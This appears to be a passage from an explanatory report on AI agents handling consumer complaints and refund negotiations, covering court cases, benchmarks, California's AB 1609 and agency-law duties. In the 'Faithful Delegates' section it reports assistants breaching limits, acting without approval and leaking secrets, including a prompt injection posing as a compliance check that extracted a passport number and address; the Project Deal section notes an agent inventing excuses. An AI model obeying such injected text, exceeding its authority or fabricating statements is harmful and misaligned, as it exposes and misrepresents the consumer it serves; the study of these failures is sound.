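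The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case concerned misleading advertising, so the court awarded no refunds to customers. The court didn't decide whether a chatbot's promise forms part of a contract.

In a related case, LG München I (2026), a Munich court held that AI-generated overviews in search results are the search company's own content, so the company is directly liable for false statements in them about other businesses.

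DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June 2026. The law firm sees a possible trend towards strict liability, which would make companies liable for what the chatbots on their websites tell customers, even if the companies took care. The Canadian case doesn't go that far, because Moffatt still had to show negligence. But few companies are likely to convince a tribunal that they were careful when their website contradicts their chatbot.

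American law already contains some of the same reasoning. Sookman cites an older US case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had generated. In 2025 California passed AB 316, which stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else shares the blame.

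These decisions make it risky for a company to disown a false statement that led a customer to buy something. They do not settle whether a customer can enforce a refund that a company's agent offered by mistake, or whether the customer should accept it.

### ServiceBench

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models handle complaints. Its benchmark, ServiceBench, contains 2,500 scenarios about airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery. The researchers built the scenarios from real exchanges between customers and companies on X, filling in missing details.

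At the start of each conversation, the agent has the company's record of the case and the customer's opening complaint, but not the customer's whole story. A language model plays the customer and decides what to reveal in response to the agent's messages. In an invented example, a traveller writes only that an airline lost a suitcase. The agent might have to ask to learn that the suitcase held clothes for a wedding the next day and that the traveller spent $200 replacing them. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up.

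Another language model, GPT-5, then scores the agent from 1 to 5 on three kinds of justice:

- **Interactional justice:** how well the agent treated the customer.
- **Procedural justice:** how well it handled the process.
- **Distributive justice:** how well the outcome fitted the failure and the harm it caused.

The overall score is the average of the three. Ng and colleagues also recorded "goodwill", the discretionary amount the agent was offering at the end. The amounts are presumably in US dollars, since most of the complaints concern major American brands. The table averages the results across the five industries.

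| Model | Overall score | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill | Airline goodwill | Restaurant goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | 89% | 41 | 70 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 3.58 | 96% | 48 | 91 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | 89% | 58 | 97 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 78% | 44 | 72 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.75 | 58% | 38 | 67 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | 76% | 13 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | 57% | 39 | 69 | 11 |

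Offering more money did not reliably satisfy the simulated customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered nearly three times as much as Llama 3.3 70B, but fewer customers accepted its offers. All seven models scored higher on the outcome than on how they treated the customer or handled the process.

The agents often offered compensation before the customer had fully explained the complaint. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, GPT-4o mini in 63% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. On average, the customer had revealed only 19% to 26% of the story when these models made their first offer.

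An early offer may be too low even if it looks generous. In Moffatt's case, the $200 coupon was less than a third of the loss the tribunal later recognised. When Ng and colleagues gave the agents the customer's full story at the start, the agents scored higher on all three kinds of justice and offered moderately more. Most models also offered more for severe complaints than for mild ones. A consumer might therefore do better to describe the whole problem in the first message, including their losses, and to treat a quick offer as a starting point.

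The customer's manner also affected how agents performed. Highly aggressive customers could push agents into conceding too easily, while agents often failed to take the initiative with passive customers. An assistant could help passive customers by supplying facts that the company's agent doesn't ask for.

Companies can change this behaviour cheaply. Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good examples and pairs of better and worse replies. Its average goodwill payment fell 48%, from 86 to 45, while the share of customers who accepted rose from 79% to 96%. Its outcome score also improved, so the lower payments may have been better judged. But a company could use the same method to find the smallest offer that customers will accept.

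ServiceBench is better evidence of how the models behave than of what real customers receive. A simulated customer has no money at stake and may accept an offer that a real one would refuse. The agents didn't have to follow a particular company's full policy manual, and a strict refund limit could prevent many early offers. ServiceBench also didn't test human staff, who may also offer a voucher to end a difficult conversation. All seven models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

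### Customers who can't reach a person

In its 2023 report, the CFPB described "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and gives the customer no way to reach a person. One customer, who said they owed nothing, tried to contest a debt collection notice through online chat, which kept prompting them to log in to an account they didn't have. Another expected a late fee because they couldn't get past a virtual assistant on the day a card payment was due.

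The CFPB also warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. A customer disputing a card charge could lose money if they believe they have met a deadline but the bank has recorded nothing. One customer reported that a bank's chat service twice promised to open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours, but the dispute never appeared online. It is unclear from the complaint whether a person or a chatbot made those promises, but in either case an assistant should ask for a case number and check that the dispute exists.

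The agency suggested that automated systems may be less likely than people to waive fees or negotiate. It cited a news article about software that sets rents, which is weak support for a claim about customer service. The early offers in ServiceBench suggest that language models can instead be too willing to make concessions, unless a company limits what they can give.

Much of the financial industry still used simple keyword chatbots in 2023, but similar complaints have continued since then. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, about 1% fewer than a year earlier, but reported a notable increase in those involving AI customer service and other AI tools. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) doesn't count AI complaints separately, so the size of the increase is unclear.

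The main complaints were broken promises, misleading answers and difficulty reaching a person. When a smart lock failed and shut out a family with a six-month-old baby, the company's hotline offered only an AI agent. After about 50 minutes, the mother paid for a locksmith herself. In another case, an AI agent told a used-car buyer that the price included the transfer fee. After the buyer paid a deposit, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan ($148).

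The association considers an AI agent's answers part of the company's service, much as the Canadian tribunal did. The association also urged companies to give customers a clear and convenient way to reach a person.

### Why companies automate

A chatbot can answer at any hour without making the customer wait in a queue, and it costs less than an employee. The CFPB cites a 2017 forecast that chatbots would save about $0.70 per conversation. The figure is too old to show what current systems save, and it leaves out the time customers lose when a chatbot fails.

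CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of California business groups, argues that automated systems can resolve many technical and account problems before a customer needs an employee. It says digital channels can be better than the phone for checking a customer's identity, which often involves documents and follow-up messages. It also argues that companies need to deal with emergencies and suspected fraud before routine questions, and that fixed time limits could force them to staff for their busiest hour all day.

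These arguments are strongest for routine problems. If an agent can correct a duplicate charge at once, the customer gains as much as the company. The arguments are weaker when the agent can't resolve the problem, because the company still saves an employee's time while the customer is left with the hassle.

Customers say they prefer people to AI assistants, but most would not wait long for a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The detailed answers imply that only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. Newer AI agents might lower that share.

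### California's 15-minute rule

From January 1, 2027, large companies in California must give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and customers whose account address is in the state. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), which contains the text of the law, lists these main duties:

- The company may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled.
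- When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.
- After that, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all waiting under an hour in total.

The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who introduced the bill, first announced a five-minute limit. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised that version as too rigid, and lawmakers later relaxed it. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union with an interest in protecting call-centre jobs as well as in better service.

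The rule could make a small claim worth pursuing. A customer who waits a full hour and talks for half an hour loses $22.50 worth of time at $15 an hour, which is less than the $30 expected gain from disputing the $60 charge in the earlier example.

But the law's exceptions cover some of the most common and expensive disputes. Credit reporting agencies are exempt, although most complaints to the CFPB are about credit reporting. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care or billing, so the law would not have helped Rosenberg's family with the Ventura hospital. Phone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with certain state utility rules. The time limits don't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and the law excuses delays caused by emergencies, technical failures or other events that a company couldn't foresee or control.

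Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who waits two hours can report the company but can't sue under the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether every delayed call counts separately, so 1,000 delayed calls could cost a company almost $10 million if each is a violation, or at most $5,000 if prosecutors treat them as one. A company also meets the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, even if some customers wait longer.

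The law doesn't require the person who answers to have authority to grant a refund. In June 2026 CalChamber asked lawmakers to clarify whether a company had to provide someone who could resolve the problem, but the final text defines a customer service agent only as a person who provides service or support. A company could therefore connect every caller within 15 minutes to an employee with the same $50 limit as its AI agent.

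## Experiments with AI agents on both sides

An assistant that negotiates with a company agent has to know which offers to refuse, and that depends on what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose a consumer claims $300 and has a 0.6 chance of winning before an ombudsman or a court. Going on would cost the consumer another $20 in time and expenses, and the company another $40. With p, V and c as before, and F standing for all the company's further costs, the limits are

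Consumer's minimum = p × V − c = $180 − $20 = $160

Company's maximum = p × V + F = $180 + $40 = $220

Any settlement between $160 and $220 leaves both sides better off, on average, than a ruling would. Time and money they have already spent don't affect this range, because they can't recover either one whether they settle or wait for a ruling.

| Who uses AI | Consumer's minimum | Company's maximum | Midpoint |
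|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $160 | $220 | $190 |
| The consumer, whose further costs fall to $2 | $178 | $220 | $199 |
| Both, and the company's further costs fall to $4 | $178 | $184 | $181 |

If the two sides always split the difference, the consumer would get $9 more when only the consumer used AI. If the company also automated, the consumer would get less than if neither side used AI, because automation saves the company $36 and the consumer only $18.

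But if the company expects half of such consumers to give up, refusing costs it only $110 on average, so it has no reason to offer $160. An assistant that convinces the company that the consumer will persist can therefore be worth much more than the $18 it saves.

Lower dispute costs can also prevent a settlement. Suppose the consumer puts the chance of winning a $300 claim at 0.7 and the company puts it at 0.5. Without AI, the least the consumer will accept is $210 − $20 = $190 and the most the company will pay is $150 + $40 = $190, so they can settle only at $190. With the assistant, the consumer's cost falls to $2 and the minimum rises to $208, which is more than the company will pay. An assistant that has only the consumer's account and overstates the chance of winning makes a failed settlement more likely.

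### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

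The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the versions differed, or that the real trades would come from one of the all-Opus versions. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

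Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. In the two mixed markets, 44 items were sold once by Opus and once by Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 sales in the four markets, Opus sellers got an estimated $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid an estimated $2.45 less, which is 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

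People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, but there could also be a modest preference for Opus.

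A consumer in a dispute would find a weak assistant even harder to spot. The participants compared results from all four markets, but someone who receives a $180 credit never learns that another model might have obtained $200. This is one argument for telling users when a weaker model represents them.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for them didn't pay less. These were trades among colleagues, though, and a tough style could have a different effect on a company's agent.

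Some agents also made things up. In an exchange between colleagues arranging a day out with a dog, one agent apologised for a late reply by saying that life had been busy because of a move to a new home. This was harmless there, but a similar invention in a complaint would be a false statement in the consumer's name, like the internet outages DoNotPay invented.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices trade books through Claude agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. An assistant in a dispute could have the same problem if it never asks whether the consumer would prefer a replacement this week to a refund next month.

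### Simulated buyers and sellers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on a simpler task. An AI buyer and an AI seller bargained over the price of a real product, such as an electronic device, a car or a house. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model played both roles against every model, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

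OpenAI's o3 did best overall and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The seller also had more information, as a company does when it alone can see its records and refund limits. If the same pattern holds in disputes, consumers could lose more from a better company agent than they gain from a better assistant.

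The researchers estimated how much money a weak agent loses by comparing its deals with those in a market where DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, acted as both buyer and seller. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate these percentages, which makes them a poor guide to what a weak assistant would lose on a $300 claim.

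The mistakes are more instructive:

- **Overspending:** Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3% of the time. The other seven models did so 0.4% to 4.8% of the time.
- **Overpaying:** Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, although the buyer's instructions were to avoid doing so.
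- **Endless haggling:** Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until they ran out of rounds.
- **Settling early:** Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points between the budgets that produced the largest and smallest.

Settling too early could be the most common of these errors in a dispute. An assistant that knows the consumer would take $178 might accept $180 from a company prepared to pay $220. Ng and colleagues found that company agents often offer compensation before they understand the complaint, so the assistant will have a chance to make this mistake early on.

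Newer models make fewer of the worst errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covers 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none.

But a stronger model didn't always get the larger share. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models from the other two companies, while Google's kept 48%. The advantage Anthropic saw for one of its own models over another may not hold when a consumer and a company use models from different suppliers.

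The level of patience assigned to each agent, meaning how much a delay would cost it, mattered most. It accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. Both agents knew the cost of delay for each side. A consumer who needs a refund to pay the rent is in a weak position against a company that can wait for months. The assistant can keep that need private and bargain more patiently than the consumer would.

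### How a dispute differs from a sale

A dispute differs from a sale because the consumer may have a right to a particular sum, which a third party can enforce. A seller who dislikes an offer for a bike can keep the bike, and nobody will order them to sell it for $65.

An assistant that habitually compromises can lose money the customer is owed. The Opus agents in Project Deal settled on $65 for the bike by splitting the difference between $55 and $75, which was reasonable because neither price was the correct one. But suppose a company has charged a customer $300 twice, and the bank statement gives the customer a 95% chance of winning. The lowest settlement worth accepting is $283, which is 95% of $300 minus $2 in further costs. An assistant that splits the difference between a full refund and nothing gets $150.

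Evidence can also raise a settlement more than skilful haggling can. In the first example, even a perfect negotiator can't get more than $220. But if the assistant finds a receipt that raises the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected award rises to $240 and the settlement range moves to between $238 and $280, so even the lowest settlement is above $220. The company has to see the receipt before it will raise the most it is willing to pay, so a good assistant discloses the evidence but conceals the consumer's minimum.

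An outside decision-maker also protects consumers with weaker assistants. If the company's agent outbargains the assistant, the consumer can still refuse the offer and have an ombudsman decide the case on its facts. The consumer loses this protection once the consumer or the assistant accepts a bad offer as final.

The market experiments are a better guide to disputes in which the consumer has no clear right to a fixed sum. Comcast didn't owe DoNotPay's engineer a discount, and no rule required the Ventura hospital to charge Rosenberg's family exactly what Medicare pays. In such cases, the result depends more on what each side will accept, and a stronger model might well get a better price.

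### A simulated refund desk

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested something closer to a consumer dispute. It had language models negotiate for a simulated consumer in 252 situations, most of them against an institution such as a refund desk, an insurer or a hospital's billing office. Each situation had seven versions that differed in the other side's tactics.

The assistant had instructions never to settle below a set sum. It could accept a second, higher sum without asking, but needed the consumer's approval for anything in between. It also had documents, some of which it could share only with permission, and private facts that were of no use in the negotiation. It had at most ten turns.

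The other side followed a fixed program. It would pay more if the assistant produced relevant evidence, such as a receipt from within the return period, and still more if the assistant escalated to someone with greater authority. If the assistant revealed the consumer's minimum, the program offered exactly that sum and went no higher.

Liu first tested a simple rule-based negotiator that shared useful evidence, kept secrets, escalated when necessary and asked for approval. On average, it captured 70% of the possible gain above the consumer's minimum, but it captured none when one added sentence revealed that minimum. In the $300 example, with a minimum of $178 and a maximum of $220, that sentence would reduce the settlement from about $207 to $178.

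The rule-based negotiator reached the right outcome without breaking instructions or confidentiality in 92% of cases, compared with 6% to 75% for the 17 language models. Nearly half (48%) of the models' agreements involved a breach, such as settling below the limit, acting without approval or revealing something private. Counting agreements alone would have greatly overstated the models' performance.

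Most of the models were better at holding to the consumer's minimum than at keeping it secret. In one negotiation, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint only if the credit stayed below $145, and it got $145. That model had the best overall score of the 17 tested.

False deadlines and invented company rules had almost no effect on the models. Prompt injection, in which the other side hides text in its message that the assistant mistakes for an instruction, was far more effective, lowering the success rate by an average of 12 percentage points. In one case, a message claimed to be an automated compliance check and demanded a passport number and home address, and the assistant supplied both.

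Escalation was always possible, but when an institution called its offer final and said there was no way to escalate, the models escalated in only 56% of cases. In the other 44%, tiered customer service of the kind Dukes and Zhu describe would deter the models much as it deters tired customers.

These failure rates probably overstate the risk with the best assistants available in late 2026. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, none with more than 120 billion parameters, and ran them with little or no extra reasoning. The desk was also harsher than many company agents, since language models often fail to exploit a minimum they have learned. Because the desk followed a program, the test doesn't show what happens when two language models argue over a refund.

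### A quarrel over a jersey

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two language models argued over a refund. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. They also argue about angry reviews and whether anyone should apologise.

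The researchers compared 248 human conversations with 250 simulated conversations for each of four AI models. They gave the models personalities and priorities matching those of the human participants. All four models expressed more anger than people. On the study's measure, people averaged about 0.29, GPT-4.1 about 0.47 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.65.

Claude expressed the most anger of the models but was also the most likely to settle. It almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53% of its disputes. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) puts the rate among people at about one in five.

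Neither extreme would suit a consumer. An assistant with a minimum of $178 should leave if the company's final offer is $150 and stay if it is $190. The jersey experiment can't show whether the models would have chosen well, because the buyer had no ombudsman to turn to. The researchers were also measuring how closely the models resembled people, and some models bargained in ways that didn't match their assigned priorities.

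### Neutral models

Hale and Gratch used the same dispute to test AI as a mediator. People played the 164 sellers, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. The mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which can reveal a deal that suits both.

The average priorities in the study show how. Each side divided 100 points among its aims:

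| Aim | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the refund, or avoiding it | 57 | 39 |
| Having the other side's review removed | 16 | 30 |
| Keeping one's own review | 14 | 16 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15 |

If the seller wins on the refund and the buyer wins on everything else, the buyer gets 43 points and the seller gets 39. Both do better if the buyer gets a full refund but removes their own review, apologises and leaves the seller's review alone. The buyer then gets 57 points and the seller gets 61.

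The AI mediator suggested a trade of this kind at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' messages also became less negative after it spoke. Fewer disputes ended without a deal with the AI mediator (47%) than with no mediator (54%) or a human one (58%), but differences of that size could be chance. Hale and Gratch didn't establish that a calmer conversation leads to more settlements.

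*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) used the neutral model only after the parties had made a deal. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately about what they wanted. A second step combined the two interviews into a new proposal, which replaced the original deal only if both people accepted it.

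Settling the price first makes honesty safer. A buyer with an urgent product launch would hide the deadline while the price was still open, because a seller who knew about it could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline without risking a higher price, and may find that the seller also wants to finish quickly.

Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. Participants in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group that kept its first deal. The proposal left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. It mostly added details that few of the original deals had covered, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

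The high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the new terms were valuable. Participants expected a bonus based on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, so they had a reason to accept extra ones. They never had to carry the terms out. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the added satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed.

In a consumer dispute, a neutral model could be useful once the two sides have agreed on a sum. Suppose they settle on $190. In private, the consumer might tell the model that they need the money by Friday, and the company might say that it wants the faulty product back for inspection. The model could then propose immediate payment in return for the product. It would probably not change the $190, so it couldn't correct the sum if the consumer's assistant had settled for too little.

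Who ran the model would also matter. Yang and Nyarko assume the model owes a duty to both sides and can't use what one side tells it to benefit the other. A company that offered its own "neutral" model would have a reason to break that rule, especially before a settlement. A consumer who told the model they would accept $178 could lose up to $42.

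## What an assistant owes the consumer

A human negotiator who told a company that the client would settle for $178 would break a legal duty to that client. Agency law sets out an agent's duties to the principal, the person the agent acts for. In a dispute, the principal is the consumer. US lawyers usually look up these duties in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made law that many judges follow, although it doesn't bind them.

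According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other accepts. Software is not a person, so an AI assistant probably owes the consumer nothing under these rules. But human agents' duties are a useful model because they address a problem that consumers also face with assistants. They let people trust agents whom they can't fully oversee, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. People also often know less than the agents who act for them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a patient, who depends on a physician's expertise and therefore needs the physician's loyalty.

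### Loyalty and care

Loyalty means acting for the consumer's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, even when that means disagreeing with them. Suppose a consumer wants to claim $300 but has only a 5% chance of winning, and the claim would take $20 worth of their time. The expected payout is $15, less than their time is worth, so a loyal assistant advises against the claim. A chance above 6.7% would make the claim worthwhile, so the assistant should first ask whether the consumer has a receipt or an email that would help. If the consumer still wants to complain on principle, the assistant can write an honest letter for them.

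Sitkoff explains in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors* (2013) that agents also owe a duty of care, and that a principal can recover losses or missed gains if an agent breaches its duties. The usual standard is the care, competence and diligence of agents in similar circumstances. Agents who claim special skills must perform as well as people who have them. By that standard, DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" would have had to perform like a lawyer, but the company had never tested whether it did.

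An assistant that is unsure of the law should look up the current rule for the consumer's state or country and say what it couldn't confirm. It can often act in the meantime. For the broken laptop hinge, it can draft a letter describing the fault, requesting a free repair and asking the shop to give the legal basis for any refusal. If two deadlines might apply, as they did for the missing jacket, the assistant can meet the earlier one. If an uncertain rule affects a step that costs money or can't be undone, such as paying a filing fee or dropping the claim, the consumer has to make the decision.

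*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators based on agency law, scores diligence separately from loyalty and treats it as pursuing the available remedies when the other side stonewalls. An assistant that accepts a "final" refusal without checking for an ombudsman would fall short of that standard.

### Confidentiality

An agent may not use or share the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or someone else's. It may share information that helps the principal, such as a receipt. Suppose a shop asks for a passport number when the assistant requests a refund of a card payment. The shop already has the order number and the payment record, so the assistant can decline without consulting the consumer and ask why the shop needs the passport number. If the shop won't give the refund without it, the consumer should decide whether to provide it, and the assistant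 should mention that a chargeback may be possible instead. The assistant also needs the consumer's approval to share a sensitive document that would help, such as a medical record, because sharing it can't be undone.

The same duty would limit what a provider does with the information. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that providers should need informed consent for any use beyond carrying out the user's instructions, including advertising and model training. They compare use without consent to a lawyer trading shares on a client's information, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. A record of the lowest offers that thousands of consumers accepted in disputes would be very valuable to the companies they complain about.

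Conversations with an assistant may not stay private in court. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes two US rulings from 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a court ruled that material a criminal defendant had prepared with Claude on his own initiative was not legally privileged. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court protected material that a person without a lawyer had prepared with AI for a lawsuit. While the law remains unsettled, an assistant should warn consumers that their conversation may not stay private before it asks about facts that could hurt their case.

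### Authority to settle

An agent may act only within the authority the principal has given and must follow the principal's lawful instructions. Suppose the company offers an immediate $150 to settle the earlier $300 claim, which has a 60% chance of success. With an assistant's help, continuing is worth $178 on average, or $28 more than the offer. But there is a 40% chance of getting nothing, so a consumer who needs the money for rent might sensibly take the $150.

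US lawyers must let their clients decide whether to settle, and an assistant should do the same unless the consumer has told it otherwise. Without checking with the consumer, it can ask the company how long an offer will stay open, send missing evidence and ask for a better offer. It shouldn't accept the offer or reject it outright, since the company may not repeat it.

Asking about every small offer would bring back some of the hassle. Let d be the chance that the consumer would decide differently from the assistant, L the loss from a wrong decision and t the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

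d × L > t

A five-minute interruption costs $1.25 at $15 an hour. If d is 10% and a wrong decision on the $150 offer costs $28, asking saves $2.80 on average, so the assistant should ask. If the company offers $4 back on a $5 fee, a wrong decision costs at most about $1, and asking saves only 10 cents. The consumer can decide such cases in advance, for example by letting the assistant accept any cash refund of at least 80% on claims under $20.

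A limit the consumer privately sets on what their assistant can agree to may not protect them. Under the rule of apparent authority, an agent can bind a principal without permission if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had it. If courts apply this rule to AI, a consumer who tells a company to deal with their assistant might have to honour a settlement they never approved. An assistant without authority to settle should therefore tell the company at the start that only the consumer can accept an offer, which it can do without revealing the consumer's minimum.

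Greenwood suggests that US state laws on electronic transactions may let people undo some deals that an AI agent completed without asking for confirmation. But the rule mainly protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system, so an unwanted settlement made by the consumer's own assistant might not qualify.

A settlement is worth less than the amount offered if the consumer must give up other valuable claims to get it. Suppose the company offers $200 for the $300 claim, but only if the consumer waives all other claims against it. The offer exceeds the $178 minimum, but the consumer also bought a faulty laptop from the same company and has a 30% chance of a $500 refund. That claim is worth $150 on average, so the offer is worth only $50. The assistant can ask the company to limit the waiver to the disputed charge. If the company refuses, the consumer must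 decide whether to accept, even if they had authorised the assistant to accept $200.

An agent must also keep the principal informed, a duty that California has written into law (California Civil Code, § 2020). An assistant should report offers, refusals, new deadlines and its own mistakes. If it gave the bank March 6 instead of March 16 as the missing jacket's due date, it should correct the date and tell the consumer, who might otherwise learn of the error when the shop uses it against them.

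### When a stronger assistant would do better

Consumers also need to know if another assistant would probably get them a better result, because they may not notice that theirs is weaker, as in Project Deal.

Suppose a provider's stronger model costs $20 more and wins settlements that are 5% larger. On a $200 settlement the stronger model gains the consumer $10, so the consumer should stay with the cheaper one. On a $10,000 reduction in a hospital bill it gains $500, and a loyal assistant would tell the consumer about this before the negotiation starts.

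A provider could use this duty as an excuse to sell its premium plan. It should recommend the stronger model only if it has compared both models on real disputes, and it should state the expected gain minus the extra price. Most published experiments involve sales or simulated disputes, so few providers could meet that standard today.

An assistant should recognise when a person could help the consumer more, either because the dispute calls for a lawyer or because a free ombudsman could decide it, though it can't be expected to rank every competing service.

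### Who pays the provider

A provider that takes a share of the savings wants the consumer to win, but it may also want to finish quickly. Suppose its share is 25%, and continuing the $300 dispute would cost the provider $10 in computing and staff time and the consumer a further $2.

| | Accept $150 now | Continue, with a 60% chance of $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's average gain | $112.50 | $133 |
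| Provider's average gain | $37.50 | $35 |

The provider earns $2.50 more if the consumer settles, while the consumer loses $20.50 on average. The assistant should therefore show the consumer both sets of figures before recommending the offer. A success fee also gives the provider little reason to pursue remedies that involve no money, such as correcting a credit report. With a flat subscription, the provider earns no extra fee from an early settlement but still saves money by doing less work.

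Payments from merchants are more worrying. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450 but chooses the more expensive seller because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. In a dispute, a merchant might pay the provider $15 for each customer who accepts store credit instead of disputing the charge with their bank, and the assistant might then never mention the option of a chargeback.

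Agency law allows an agent to accept payments from merchants only if the principal, here the consumer, consents after learning all the material facts. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the consumer could expect. A vague sentence about "partners" in the terms of service would hardly qualify. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because consumers may never see the options an agent rejected. They would also ban steering that materially harms the user. A dispute service could avoid the problem by refusing merchants' money.

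A third conflict arises when the provider's model also runs the company's agent. A human agent may act for both sides only if both consent, and must then deal fairly with each and tell them facts that would affect their decisions. That duty to disclose is hard to reconcile with keeping secret the lowest offer the consumer would accept.

If a consumer's assistant and a company's assistant run on the same model but have separate instructions and can't see each other's data, they are more like two lawyers who went to the same law school than a single agent. But the model's provider earns money from both sides, and a large company is a more valuable customer than someone with a $300 claim. The company could also run thousands of practice negotiations against the model to learn how low an offer it tends to accept. The provider should at least disclose that it serves both sides, keep their data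 separate and let an outsider check whether consumers get worse settlements when both sides use its model.

### Why the duties should bind the provider

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. Nobody could enforce such a duty against the software itself, because it has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The companies also decide how to charge, what data to keep and whose payments to accept. The assistant's conduct would still matter as evidence of whether a company had met its duty.

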